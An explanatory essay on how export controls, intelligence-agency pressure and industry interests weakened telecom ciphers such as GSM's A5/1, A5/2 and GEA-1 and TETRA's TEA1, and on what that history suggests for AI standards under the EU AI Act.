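# How government and industry interests shaped telecom security standards, and what that predicts for AI standards

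## How are telecom and AI standards made, and what can go wrong with them?

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to follow, so that their products work together or so that buyers can rely on a known level of quality or safety. Telecom standards define, for example, the format of a text message and how a phone proves to a network which customer it belongs to. They also determine how private a call is by specifying which cipher encrypts it, how long the secret key is, and what a network must be able to hand to the police. Most of the people who write these standards are engineers who work for equipment makers, network operators and governments, which do not all want the same amount of protection. Some telecom standards have given users strong security, but others contained encryption that the designers had made weak on purpose, or flaws that the industry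 knew about and left in place for years.

Committees of the same type are now writing standards for artificial intelligence. The EU's 2024 AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of its rules for high-risk systems to such standards. The telecom record is long and much of it is public, so it gives some basis for judging what the AI committees are likely to produce.

### From proposal to publication

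Procedures differ between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same six broad stages in all of them, starting with a proposal and a drafting group. The process that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes on its website is typical. Someone proposes a new standard, and the national members of the relevant committee have three months to vote on whether it is needed. A simple majority must agree, and at least five members must commit to active participation and nominate experts. Those experts, who act as independent specialists rather than national delegates, write a working draft. The parent committee's members then comment on successive versions until they reach consensus. Next, all of ISO's national members have three months to consult at home and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating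 members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If it also passes a final two-month yes-or-no vote under the same thresholds, ISO publishes it. The fixed-length ballots take eight months in total, excluding drafting time.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a matter of substance. It need not be unanimous. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance gives European committees the same definition. Mark Nottingham, a long-time participant in internet standards work, says consensus appeals to people because they see it as a way to avoid the gaming and politics that come with voting.

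But the chair decides whether opposition is sustained and whether the issue is substantial. For *The participation of civil society in ETSI from the perspective of throughput legitimacy*, Volpato and Eliantonio (2024) interviewed representatives of the consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups that take part in European telecom standards. One of them said that when an objector has few votes, at best the chair accepts the objection and calls a vote, in which "one single participant can still outvote you". Everyone in the room knows this beforehand, so the objection also carries little weight in the search for consensus.

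Pete Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes two other ways in which apparent agreement can hide an unresolved problem. In one, a minority still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed but is too worn out to keep arguing, and the chair takes its silence as agreement. In the other, two camps each drop their objection to the other's proposal, and both flawed proposals go into the text. Resnick regards neither as consensus, because nobody has answered the technical objections.

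### The bodies and their rules

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, took over the GSM mobile phone standard and wrote TETRA, the radio standard that many police forces use. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, and companies, universities and public authorities join it directly. Members that pay higher fees get more votes. Under ETSI's *Contribution classes*, a micro-enterprise pays €3,150 a year and has a voting weight of 3, while a company with more than €8 billion in relevant turnover pays €162,450 and has a weight of 29. The gap used to be wider. Volpato and Eliantonio report that in 2022 the consumer and environmental groups had a weight of 1 each, while some corporate groups had more than 100. Since a reform in 2023, only national standards organisations from the EU and its free-trade partners vote on ETSI standards that the European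 Commission has requested. Members see the drafts, and anyone can download the finished standards for free, as ETSI's Ultan Mulligan (2017) pointed out. But many telecom ciphers came from ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), which is small and closed.

3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, has specified mobile networks since 3G. Its partners are seven standards bodies from Japan, China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India, and a company takes part by joining one of them. Under 3GPP's working procedures (2025), every group should seek consensus first. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass. Subsidiaries can hold separate memberships, so one corporate group may cast up to sixteen votes. Outsiders can see much of this work. For *Infrastructural Insecurity* (ten Oever and Becker, 2023), two University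 of Amsterdam researchers downloaded more than 71,000 emails from the mailing list of 3GPP's security group and about 7,000 from that of its wiretapping group.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, has no members. It treats everyone who takes part as an individual volunteer, including people whose employers pay them to be there. Anyone can join a mailing list, but attending meetings costs money, according to a guide for campaigners from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025). Because the IETF has no members to vote, chairs look for "rough consensus" and sometimes ask each side of a question to hum so they can gauge opinion in the room.

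ISO and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, work through national standards institutes and run a joint committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, do the same for Europe. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), national members appoint the experts who draft standards, the public enquiry lasts twelve weeks and the final vote lasts eight. In CEN, a standard passes if it gets 55% of the votes cast and the countries in favour have 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Every national member must then adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The public can comment during the enquiry, but working documents must stay inside the organisation. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its make-up is disputed.

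### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Most of these standards are voluntary, but telecom manufacturers need interoperability, the ability of one company's equipment to work with another's. 3GPP writes its specifications so that phones can roam worldwide, and a phone that departs from them may not connect. A manufacturer could build a stronger cipher into a handset, but networks built to the standard would not support it. The protection the committee chooses, whether strong or weak, therefore reaches almost every user, and a later fix doesn't help until both phones and networks have it.

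In EU product law, the pressure to follow standards comes from legislation. Since 1985, many EU laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the process in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. The Commission asks one of the three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard. Commission officials may observe and advise but do not draft. They then check the finished text against the law, and if they are satisfied, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, which means the law presumes that a product that follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2012) places this presumption of conformity at the centre of the internal market. A company may prove compliance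 in some other way, but it must then make the case itself, which few want to do.

Citation is not automatic. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the AI Act's rule on quality management because "risk" means different things in the two texts. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after it is cited. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act and was already concerned about delay.

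A weak telecom standard leaves a vulnerability in every device that follows it. Under the AI Act, a weak standard could also give a company a legal defence against complaints about the vulnerability.

### Keys, export licences and wiretaps

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows the cipher but not the key can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values. Forty bits give 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, keys. Sixty-four bits give 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, times as many.

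| Effective key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 54 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 7 months |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | more than 10<sup>22</sup> years |

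On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, and can cut the time further by adding machines. The speed in the table is illustrative, but the ratios between the rows are the same at any speed.

A cipher's stated key length can be misleading. Suppose a cipher takes a 64-bit key, but the system always sets 24 of those bits to zero. The attacker has only 40 bits to search, and the search time falls from 585 years to 18 minutes. The number of key bits an attacker really has to search is called the effective key length. A shortcut inside the cipher can also reduce it. Customers who cannot inspect the design cannot tell whether the effective key length is shorter than the stated one.

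Governments have influenced these numbers mainly through two kinds of law. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain technology abroad. In the 1990s they covered strong encryption, so they affected how strong a company could make a cipher it wanted to sell to foreign customers. Lawful interception rules require network operators to give authorised agencies, such as police with a warrant, access to communications. These rules can leave the cipher unchanged, because agencies can get the call from inside the network, where the operator already has it in readable form.

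### Three tests for a standard

A standard is *robust* if a product that does only what the text requires resists the threats the standard is meant to address. A cipher meant to stop hobbyists with radio scanners can be robust even if an intelligence agency can break it, unless its promoters promised more. Limiting the test to what the text requires matters because some protections are optional. In the 2022 talk *5G Security Update*, Ericsson security specialist John Preuß Mattsson pointed out that 5G can encrypt a subscriber's permanent identifier, which earlier networks could expose to eavesdroppers. Equipment must support this encryption, but an operator can leave it off and still comply, so the identifier is protected only where the operator has turned encryption on.

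A standard is *timely* if a usable text exists before people need it, which means before a new product goes on sale or before a legal duty applies. When researchers publish a flaw, timeliness depends on how long after publication it takes to fix the standard and then the equipment, and these two delays should be measured separately. A harmonised standard can serve its legal purpose only once the Commission cites it.

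A standard is *compromised* if an interest other than protecting the people who rely on it made that protection weaker than it would otherwise have been. Showing this requires identifying a party with such an interest, a change to the text (or a refusal to change it), and a link between the two. The clearest case is deliberate weakness, a reduction in security that the designers intended, but a company that blocks a repair to save money can also compromise a standard without wishing anyone harm. An ordinary engineering trade-off, such as less computation in exchange for longer battery life, does not count if the committee weighed it openly and users got the benefit. A state's demand for weaker protection does count, even if it was lawful and public, so calling a standard compromised does not settle whether the reason was good.

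The three answers can differ for the same standard. A committee can publish a weak standard by mistake, without anyone having compromised it, or finish an excellent one five years late. It can also make robustness easy to achieve by listing few threats, in which case the question is who wanted the list short.

### Four routes of influence

A state can weaken the design itself. Its officials may sit on the standards committee, pressure a national manufacturer, or signal which ciphers will get an export licence. Anyone with enough computing power can then break the resulting cipher, not only the government that asked for it. The ciphers of GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system, are the usual example.

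A state can instead require the network to include a function that delivers communications to the authorities, even if the mathematics is sound. 3GPP's procedures make this easy. Options that reflect the regulations of a country or region "shall be included" in the specifications, and the technical groups "should not debate the inclusion or rejection of such options". A government therefore needs only a domestic law and doesn't have to persuade the engineers. Security then depends on who controls the function and whether anyone else can gain access to it.

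Companies can lower protection just because they want to avoid new equipment, more processing or another year of testing, even if they have no other objection to better security. This motive is hard to tell apart from good engineering. Resnick imagines a working group that admits one protocol is cleaner but picks the other, because its members have already written a lot of similar code and an untested design might not interoperate. Resnick treats that as a legitimate decision, provided the group has really considered the objection. A firm that only wants to protect an old investment can make the same argument.

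Members can also delay or weaken a protection, whatever their reasons. Where a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, 30% can block it, and a threat to withhold consensus may block it without a vote. Members often weaken a protection through a compromise that keeps it in the document but makes it optional.

These routes overlap. A government that wants a weak standard may find that a few reluctant manufacturers do its work unprompted.

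### What the evidence can prove

At a meeting in Reno, 3GPP's security group considered adding forward secrecy to the main method by which 5G phones prove their identity, but the proposal failed. Forward secrecy stops someone who steals a long-term key today from reading conversations recorded earlier. According to Preuß Mattsson, companies from France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected without giving technical reasons, while Swedish, Finnish, Chinese, German and other American companies were in favour.

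Committee papers, such as the report of that meeting, are the best evidence of what members proposed, when they proposed it, and who opposed it, but they seldom give the reasons. Ten Oever and Becker studied 525 meeting reports going back to 1999 and describe the decision process as only "partially" visible in such files, which don't record conversations in corridors or calls from ministries.

Participants can supply some of what the papers omit, such as that an objector offered no argument. But their memories fade, and their employers have positions. Ericsson was promoting a forward-secrecy method at the time. That doesn't make Preuß Mattsson's account wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the minutes.

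Ten Oever and Becker go further and conclude that the refusal served the geopolitical interests of states, since the secret services of the United States and the United Kingdom had exploited the same weakness before. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is an inference from where companies have their headquarters, and American companies were on both sides. The record proves that members blocked a protection, but not that a government told them to, and cost remains a possible explanation.

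Later technical analysis answers a narrower question, but with much more certainty. Researchers who have a cipher's design can establish its effective key length without relying on anyone's memory or loyalty. Intent is harder to infer from a design, because haste or ignorance can also produce a bad cipher. The case for intent is strong when the weakness saves no resources. For example, a cipher that takes in a 64-bit key but ignores 24 of the bits needs no fewer resources to run than one that uses them all, so efficiency cannot explain the weakness. Even then, analysis alone rarely identifies who asked for the weakness. The firmest findings combine a measured weakness with a document or witness account that explains it.

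How much of this material is public depends on the standards body. Anyone can read 3GPP's mailing lists and reports, but SAGE worked in private. For JTC 21, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. A lack of public records from a closed committee is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened there.

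## Why was the encryption in second-generation mobile phones made weak?

GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile phone system, was the first public digital telecom standard to include substantial cryptography. Its ciphers protect calls and data on the radio link between a phone and the network. Three of them take a 64-bit key but give far less protection than a key of that length should.

| Cipher | Designed | Use | Stated key length | Effective key length |
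|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1988–89 | Calls, mainly in Europe | 64 bits | 54 bits |
| A5/2 | 1992–93 | Calls in export markets | 64 bits | about 16 bits |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | Mobile data | 64 bits | 40 bits |

Export controls help explain all three. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated these controls through a committee called COCOM, which tried to keep militarily useful technology, including strong encryption, from the Soviet bloc and some other countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser agreement among 33 industrial countries, later replaced it. Some engineers who worked on GSM also remember more direct pressure over A5/1, and one of them traced that pressure to British intelligence.

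### A5/1: a compromise at 54 bits

According to 3GPP's *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999), a special GSM Algorithm Expert Group developed A5/1, the original GSM cipher for calls. SAGE, ETSI's closed group of cipher designers, did not yet exist.

The fullest account of how the key length was chosen relies on the memories of four men involved in the work, whom Færaas (2014) interviewed for the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*. One of them, Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor, said the starting proposal was a 128-bit key, which the engineers expected to stay secure for 15 years. Britain then asked for 48 bits, which surprised Audestad. West Germany objected because it wanted strong encryption against East German spying. According to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure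 from the UK*, the two sides settled on a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, which left 54 effective bits.

A 54-bit key takes 64 times as long to search for as a 48-bit key, but a full 64-bit key takes 1,024 times as long as a 54-bit one. The compromise was therefore much closer in practice to what Britain wanted than the stated key length suggested.

The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* quotes Thomas Haug, a former Ericsson engineer and one of GSM's main architects, as saying a British delegate told him that the secret services wanted weaker security "so they could eavesdrop more easily". *How GCHQ kept the world’s cellphones insecure* (2014), a blog post with longer extracts from the interviews, includes the claim that Britain wanted to be sure one particular Asian country could not escape surveillance. A third engineer, Michel Mouly, told Aftenposten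 that other countries had also wanted weaker encryption. He would not name them but said they were not in Western Europe.

The engineers were recalling events from about 25 years earlier. They spoke soon after documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency had bugged Angela Merkel's mobile phone, which may have influenced how they saw the old argument. Audestad, who described who asked for which key length, worked on the project, but Haug's account of the motive is second-hand.

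Some of this has older support. In April 1998, John Markoff reported in the New York Times that University of California researchers who had broken GSM's protection against phone cloning believed they had also found signs of deliberate weakening to allow government surveillance (reposted as *NYT on GSM Hack*, Young 1998). Their suspicion came at least partly from the ten zeros at the end of the key. Those zeros match Audestad's figure of 54 bits, and they saved no resources. But they do not show who asked for them, and because they were public knowledge by 2014, they are not a fully independent check on Audestad's memory.

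The British cryptographer Ross Anderson had described a similar dispute four years before that, in a newsgroup post titled *A5* (Anderson, 1994). He wrote that his "spies" had told him of a "terrific row" in the mid-1980s between the signals intelligence agencies of NATO countries. According to the post, Germany wanted strong encryption because of its long border with the Eastern bloc, the others did not, and they adopted a French design. Anderson posted this two decades before the Aftenposten interviews, so hindsight after Snowden cannot explain why the accounts agree about Germany. But his sources are anonymous, and the post does not single out Britain. It also fits poorly with Mouly's remark, since a French design suggests that at least one other Western European country was closely involved.

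The best written evidence points to export restrictions instead. In 2000, a joint working party of GSM's security committee and the mobile industry's association asked for permission to develop a stronger cipher. In 3GPP's *Report to SMG Plenary*, the working party explained that A5/1 had an effective key length of less than 64 bits because its designers had worked "when stronger algorithms were not exportable". The working party didn't name a country or give the exact key length. Its members were experts, but they were writing more than ten years after A5/1 was designed and had no need to go into the politics.

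Export control probably limited the choice of cipher, but it does not explain everything. Computing notes that manufacturers could not have sold phones with 128-bit encryption in communist Eastern Europe. Yet West Germany, which also belonged to COCOM, argued for a longer key. ETSI later wrote that the designers had made A5/1 specifically for the operators who had signed up to GSM at the time, before the system spread beyond Europe. Even the weakened cipher was not freely exportable. Anderson recalls a dispute in 1993 over sales to the Middle East, when the official position was that the cipher was too strong to let Saddam Hussein have it. A year later, officials were arguing that public discussion of its weakness might harm exports.

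The surveillance and export control explanations overlap, because governments restricted the export of encryption largely to keep reading foreign communications. A British delegate who wanted to listen to calls in Asia and an official who refused a licence for strong encryption could have been pursuing the same policy. There is good evidence that A5/1 was weakened on purpose. Britain probably led the effort, but that conclusion depends on the engineers' recollections.

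### A5/2: a second cipher for other countries

The origin of A5/2 is much better documented, because ETSI published an account of it. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), operators in many parts of the world had started to take up GSM, and exporting A5/1 to them risked breaking various countries' laws. The GSM MoU, an association of operators that had agreed to deploy the system, therefore decided to have a second cipher developed. The report reprints the association's policy of March 1993, which sorted countries into three groups:

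- Operators in countries that belonged to CEPT, the European conference of telecom administrations, or were full members of COCOM could use A5/1.
- Most countries under a COCOM embargo could not buy GSM at all. A few might get it with the encryption "irreversibly disabled".
- Everyone else would get A5/2.

An operator could install only its own group's cipher in its base stations. But all future phones would support A5/1, A5/2 and an unencrypted mode, so that the industry could keep controls on handsets to a minimum. A customer in Paris would therefore carry a phone containing A5/2, the cipher meant for export markets.

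SAGE started work in November 1992 and delivered the cipher, A5/2, on 31 March 1993, about two months early, because the need had become more urgent. Of the seven organisations in SAGE, two designed the cipher and five evaluated it, with a total budget of less than 16 person-months. The designers had to seek approval from the authorities in their own countries, and they believed they could get it only if the cipher's structure differed from A5/1's. Six national authorities confirmed that A5/2 was suitable for use under the policy. The authorities could influence the design without sitting on the committee, because SAGE could not release a cipher for export without their acceptance.

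The security requirement was only that a GSM call be no more vulnerable to eavesdropping on its radio link than a call on an ordinary fixed line. SAGE reported that its mathematical analysis of the A5/2 cipher had found nothing that could serve as the basis for a practical attack, and all its members said they were satisfied. It kept the detailed evaluation secret. SAGE's assurance did not hold up once outsiders had reverse-engineered the cipher in 1999. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, a 2022 talk by Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, put the best known attack on A5/2 at 2<sup>16</sup> steps (about 65,000), which is trivial for any computer. The industry withdrew the cipher in 2007.

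Export control led to A5/2, as ETSI, which designed it, stated in writing. ETSI did not write that A5/2 had to be weaker than A5/1, but the inference is strong. If national authorities would not allow A5/1 in certain countries but would allow A5/2, the obvious reason is that A5/2 was easier to break. It is less clear that anyone wanted a cipher quite this weak. A small team working for five months under pressure could have made it weaker than the authorities intended. If so, the evaluators missed an enormous weakness; otherwise they knew about it and gave the public a misleading assurance.

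### GEA-1: 40 bits of security from a 64-bit key

In the late 1990s, GSM gained a data service called GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection. GPRS used different protocols from voice calls, so it needed its own cipher, GEA-1, which ETSI at first called GEA.

According to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998), a SAGE task force formally started work on the GPRS cipher in January 1998 and finished the design in early May. Six organisations took part, with a budget of 429 working days, including about 205 for design and 150 for evaluation. GSM's security committee had asked for a cipher that would last at least ten years and give protection at least comparable to GSM's existing encryption. It also said that minimal export restrictions were "desired", because GSM was used worldwide.

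The task force turned that wish into a firmer condition. Its design criteria stated that the cipher "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions", and then that its strength should be "optimized taking into account the above requirement". SAGE was to make the cipher as strong as export rules would permit. This was public in 1998, but the report did not state how strong a cipher the rules permitted. It gave the key length as 64 bits and concluded that the cipher offered "an adequate level of security" in its operational context. Six national authorities again confirmed that companies could, in principle, export it.

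Hardly anyone outside SAGE could check that conclusion. ETSI gave the design only to companies that had a use for it and would sign a confidentiality agreement, and SAGE did not share its evaluation. Four manufacturers took part in a trial before release, but they received a modified version of equivalent complexity and performance, so the trial did not test the real cipher's security.

Two decades later, an anonymous source gave GEA-1 and its successor to a group of European academics, who confirmed that the designs were genuine by checking them against published test data and commercial phones. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) then showed that GEA-1 provides only 40 bits of security. The cipher uses its key to set up an internal starting state, and one part of that state could take only 2<sup>40</sup> values when it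 should have been able to take close to 2<sup>64</sup>.

The researchers wanted to know whether this could have been an accident. They kept the structure of the relevant part of GEA-1, replaced its constants with random ones of the same kind, and measured how many bits each new design lost. They repeated this a million times:

| Bits lost | Designs out of a million |
|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | 998,027 |
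| 5 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 366 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 8 | 26 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 |
| *24* | *GEA-1 itself* |

Each additional lost bit makes a design roughly four times rarer. If the pattern continues, about one design in 200 trillion would lose 24 bits. Christof Beierle, one of the researchers, gave similar odds in a statement from CASA (2021), the security research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum. He said such a loss was about as likely as getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row.

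The test rules out chance, but the designers could in theory have picked these constants for some unrelated reason and missed the side effect. Other evidence makes this hard to believe. Beierle and colleagues found that another central component of GEA-1 follows sound, well-known design principles, so the designers were competent. A separate team also spent months evaluating the cipher. And the weakness leaves 40 bits of security, a familiar threshold in the export rules of the time. Beierle and colleagues concluded that the weakness was intentional, but wrote only that 40 bits "might" have been the limit for getting approval. CASA went further in its statement and called the weakness a "backdoor".

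ETSI did not dispute the central finding. Its spokesperson told the news site Vice that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1", a reply also quoted in Knight's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*. The responsible organisation thus acknowledged that an outside constraint had limited the algorithm's strength, which could not be established from the mathematics alone. The statement does not identify the regulation or who decided on 40 bits.

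### Was there a 40-bit rule?

French law is the reason usually suggested for the weak encryption. Until the late 1990s, anyone in France who wanted to use, supply, import or export encryption for confidentiality needed authorisation from the prime minister. The government did not publish its criteria, and the office in charge gave no reasons for its decisions. A 1998 decree exempted encryption that an attacker could break by trying no more than 2<sup>40</sup> keys.

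The French decree's 40-bit exemption covered use and import, but not supply or export, according to the translation in a paper by Beierle and colleagues. The shared figure suggests a link to GEA-1's 40 bits, and some accounts treat the exemption as their origin. A later talk by Beierle and colleagues, in 2022, included the broader statement that France allowed the export of 40-bit cryptography after 1998. The decree had a separate exemption for civilian mobile phones without end-to-end encryption, which included export but had no 40-bit condition. Base stations had their own exemption, which did not cover export.

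So the published French rules did not require a 40-bit cipher in phones. They did require authorisation to export base stations, and officials may well have applied an unwritten 40-bit limit when deciding whether to grant it. Other countries may have done the same, since SAGE consulted six national authorities and its report does not record what any of them asked for. ETSI itself has named export control as the general cause, but no public document explains the choice of 40 bits.

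There is also no evidence that an intelligence agency helped with the design. In CASA's *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*, an interview with the researchers, Gregor Leander said they could not rule out that members of the secret services had worked at ETSI at the time. He also said nobody knows whether anyone used the weakness to spy. GEA-1 is therefore a stronger case of deliberate weakness than A5/1, but a weaker case of direct involvement by spies.

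The history of GEA-1's successor supports the export explanation. SAGE produced GEA-2 about a year after GEA-1. By then governments had relaxed the controls, an ETSI spokesperson said, according to Vice's *Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*. Charles Brookson, who chaired the working party that asked for a stronger voice cipher in 2000, had given the same explanation in 2001. GEA-2 does not contain GEA-1's weakness, but its security still falls well short of 64 bits. Beierle and colleagues found an attack equivalent to about 2<sup>45</sup> trials, though it needs far more intercepted data than the attack on GEA-1. They saw no sign that this shortfall was intentional, which makes GEA-1's weakness stand out more.

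### Was a weak cipher better than none?

The obvious defence of these ciphers is that without them many people would have had no encryption at all. This argument is strongest for A5/2. The operators' 1993 policy already provided for networks with encryption permanently switched off, and a government that refused to license A5/1 for a country might have insisted that networks there have no encryption. Even a poor cipher stops an eavesdropper with only a radio receiver and no technical knowledge.

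The benefit shrank once outsiders knew how A5/2 worked, and the harm extended beyond the export markets. The policy put A5/2 into phones everywhere, and a weak cipher in a phone can endanger the customer even if their network never chooses it. Beierle and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, a phone that merely supports GEA-1 can expose data it sent earlier under a stronger cipher.

Europe had a stronger option than A5/1, so it did not have to choose between a weak cipher and none. Engineers had proposed 128-bit keys, and West Germany wanted strong encryption. The first GSM specifications allowed only one cipher, so choosing one too strong to export would have limited sales. But according to ETSI, the specifications were later changed to support up to seven ciphers so that different regions could use different ones. If the designers had allowed for this from the start, Europeans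 could have had a stronger cipher at home while manufacturers sold a weaker one abroad.

By 1998 that option existed for calls, but ETSI made a single exportable cipher for mobile data, so customers in countries that faced no export barrier also got only 40-bit security. American companies had made a similar choice earlier, and they had a commercial reason to accept what the government wanted. WirelessNOW (1997) reported that in 1992 the US wireless industry had adopted encryption weaker than experts recommended, partly because a design that met export rules let manufacturers save money by making one phone for all markets.

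GEA-1 also gave poor protection against eavesdroppers other than spies. Its weakness was practical to exploit with the computers of the 2000s, and by 2022 an ordinary laptop could do it in two and a half hours, according to the same talk. Most internet traffic in the early 2000s had no other encryption, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could read nearly everything. The timing also weakens the defence, because GEA-2 probably existed by the time operators started to deploy GPRS in 2000, although manufacturers may already have built GEA-1 into their equipment. GEA-1 was still in wide use in 2011, and researchers found it in phones years after ETSI had banned it from new ones.

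Export rules did not always force designers to weaken a cipher. SAGE also designed BEANO, an algorithm to protect the data that operators use to manage their networks. The group wanted it to be both very secure and widely exportable. According to 3GPP, it reconciled these aims through a licence that allowed BEANO only for network management and explicitly excluded protecting users' data. Such a licence would not have helped GSM callers, but it suggests that governments could tolerate strong encryption abroad as long as they kept access to customers' communications.

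The defence also assumes that people knew how strong the encryption was. A company that knew GEA-1 offered only 40 bits of security could have added its own encryption for sensitive data. But ETSI's public report listed a 64-bit key and described the cipher's security as adequate. Insiders' descriptions were more revealing. In its 1999 survey of ETSI's ciphers, 3GPP described one for wireless computer networks as having minimal export restrictions and "a basic level of security". It used almost the same words for TEA1, a cipher for professional radio whose real strength stayed secret for much longer.

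## Why did a weakened radio cipher stay hidden for 25 years?

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for two-way radios and their networks. "Trunked" means that the system assigns channels automatically, so many groups can share the same frequencies. ETSI published the standard in 1995, and more than 100 countries now use it. It is the most common police radio system outside the United States. Airports, harbours, railways, pipelines and electricity companies also use TETRA for speech and sometimes to send commands to remote equipment.

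TEA1, one of the ciphers in the TETRA radio standard, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. Most of the people who relied on it had no way of knowing this until July 2023, when the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue made it public. The designers, the radio manufacturers and a few officials in at least one government already knew.

### Who could buy which cipher

TETRA's original ciphers protect the radio link between a handset and a base station. There are four, all with 80-bit keys:

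| Cipher | Intended users | Effective key length |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Companies and infrastructure operators worldwide; some police and armed forces outside Europe | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and armed forces in Europe | 80 bits (no known reduction) |
| TEA3 | The same kinds of organisation outside Europe | 80 bits (no known reduction) |
| TEA4 | Companies, though few have used it | 56 bits |

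Customers could not choose freely from this list. European police forces paid for TEA2, and its rules are so strict that even firms that repair or destroy TEA2 radios need a licence, so a power company could not switch to it. TEA3 depended on export approval. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that some western European companies had failed to get permission to sell TEA3 abroad and had supplied TEA1 instead. Their interview, Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, is the fullest public account of these decisions from inside ETSI.

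TEA1 spread well beyond its intended customers. Gert Roelofsen, who led the group responsible for TETRA's security during its development, said it was meant for police forces outside Europe. But some countries that used it later joined the EU, NATO or the Schengen area, and the port of Rotterdam adopted it too, according to Techzine's *Dutch government insisted on backdoor in TETRA system*. Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* reports at least two dozen critical infrastructure users in the United States, including electric utilities, an oil refinery and three international airports.

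### From 80 bits to 32

Midnight Blue's three researchers began work in January 2021 with a grant from the NLnet foundation, partly funded by the European Commission. ETSI would show the ciphers only to approved parties who promised to keep them secret. The researchers wanted to publish, so they recovered three of the four ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They reported their findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021, then waited more than a year and a half to publish so that manufacturers and users could prepare. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes the five vulnerabilities they found, which they named TETRA:BURST.

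The weakness in TEA1 shortens the effective key by 48 bits, which cuts the number of keys to search by a factor of 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 281 trillion. In a test, Midnight Blue found the key in about a minute on a normal laptop.

Murgatroyd suggested that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, though he said he could "only assume" so. The researchers responded by running their test on a 1998 Toshiba laptop with Windows 95, which found the key in 12.5 hours, according to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), a page on a Dutch website about the history of cipher machines. At that speed, an 80-bit search would take roughly 400 billion years. So one person with a home computer could have found a TEA1 key almost from the start. Even GEA-1, the weakened cipher for mobile data, had 256 times as many keys to try.

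An eavesdropper who finds the key can read a network's traffic. Midnight Blue said an attacker could also send false messages, for instance to open circuit breakers in an electrical substation. Murgatroyd doubted that someone who could read the traffic could also send false messages, because TETRA radios and base stations check each other's identity. In the programme of the 2025 hacker camp WHY2025, the researchers announced a demonstration of such an attack on an industrial control network, and described the attack as "previously theoretical".

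### What ETSI's chair confirmed

When Zetter asked whether the reduction had been a condition for exporting TEA1, Murgatroyd said it had. If the key had given 80 bits of real protection, he said, "it wouldn't be exportable". He said ETSI would have preferred the strongest key possible, but the cipher had to be exportable.

This makes TEA1 a clear case of a compromised standard by the test used for the GSM ciphers. Governments had an interest in weaker encryption abroad, the designers shortened the key, and the chair of the responsible committee linked the shorter key to that interest. The case for British pressure on A5/1, by contrast, depends on engineers' memories. TEA4 also supports the export explanation. In 1999, 3GPP noted that the Wassenaar countries had recently agreed to control exports of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, and that SAGE still had two TETRA ciphers to design.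 One of those ciphers, TEA4, has an effective key length of exactly 56 bits.

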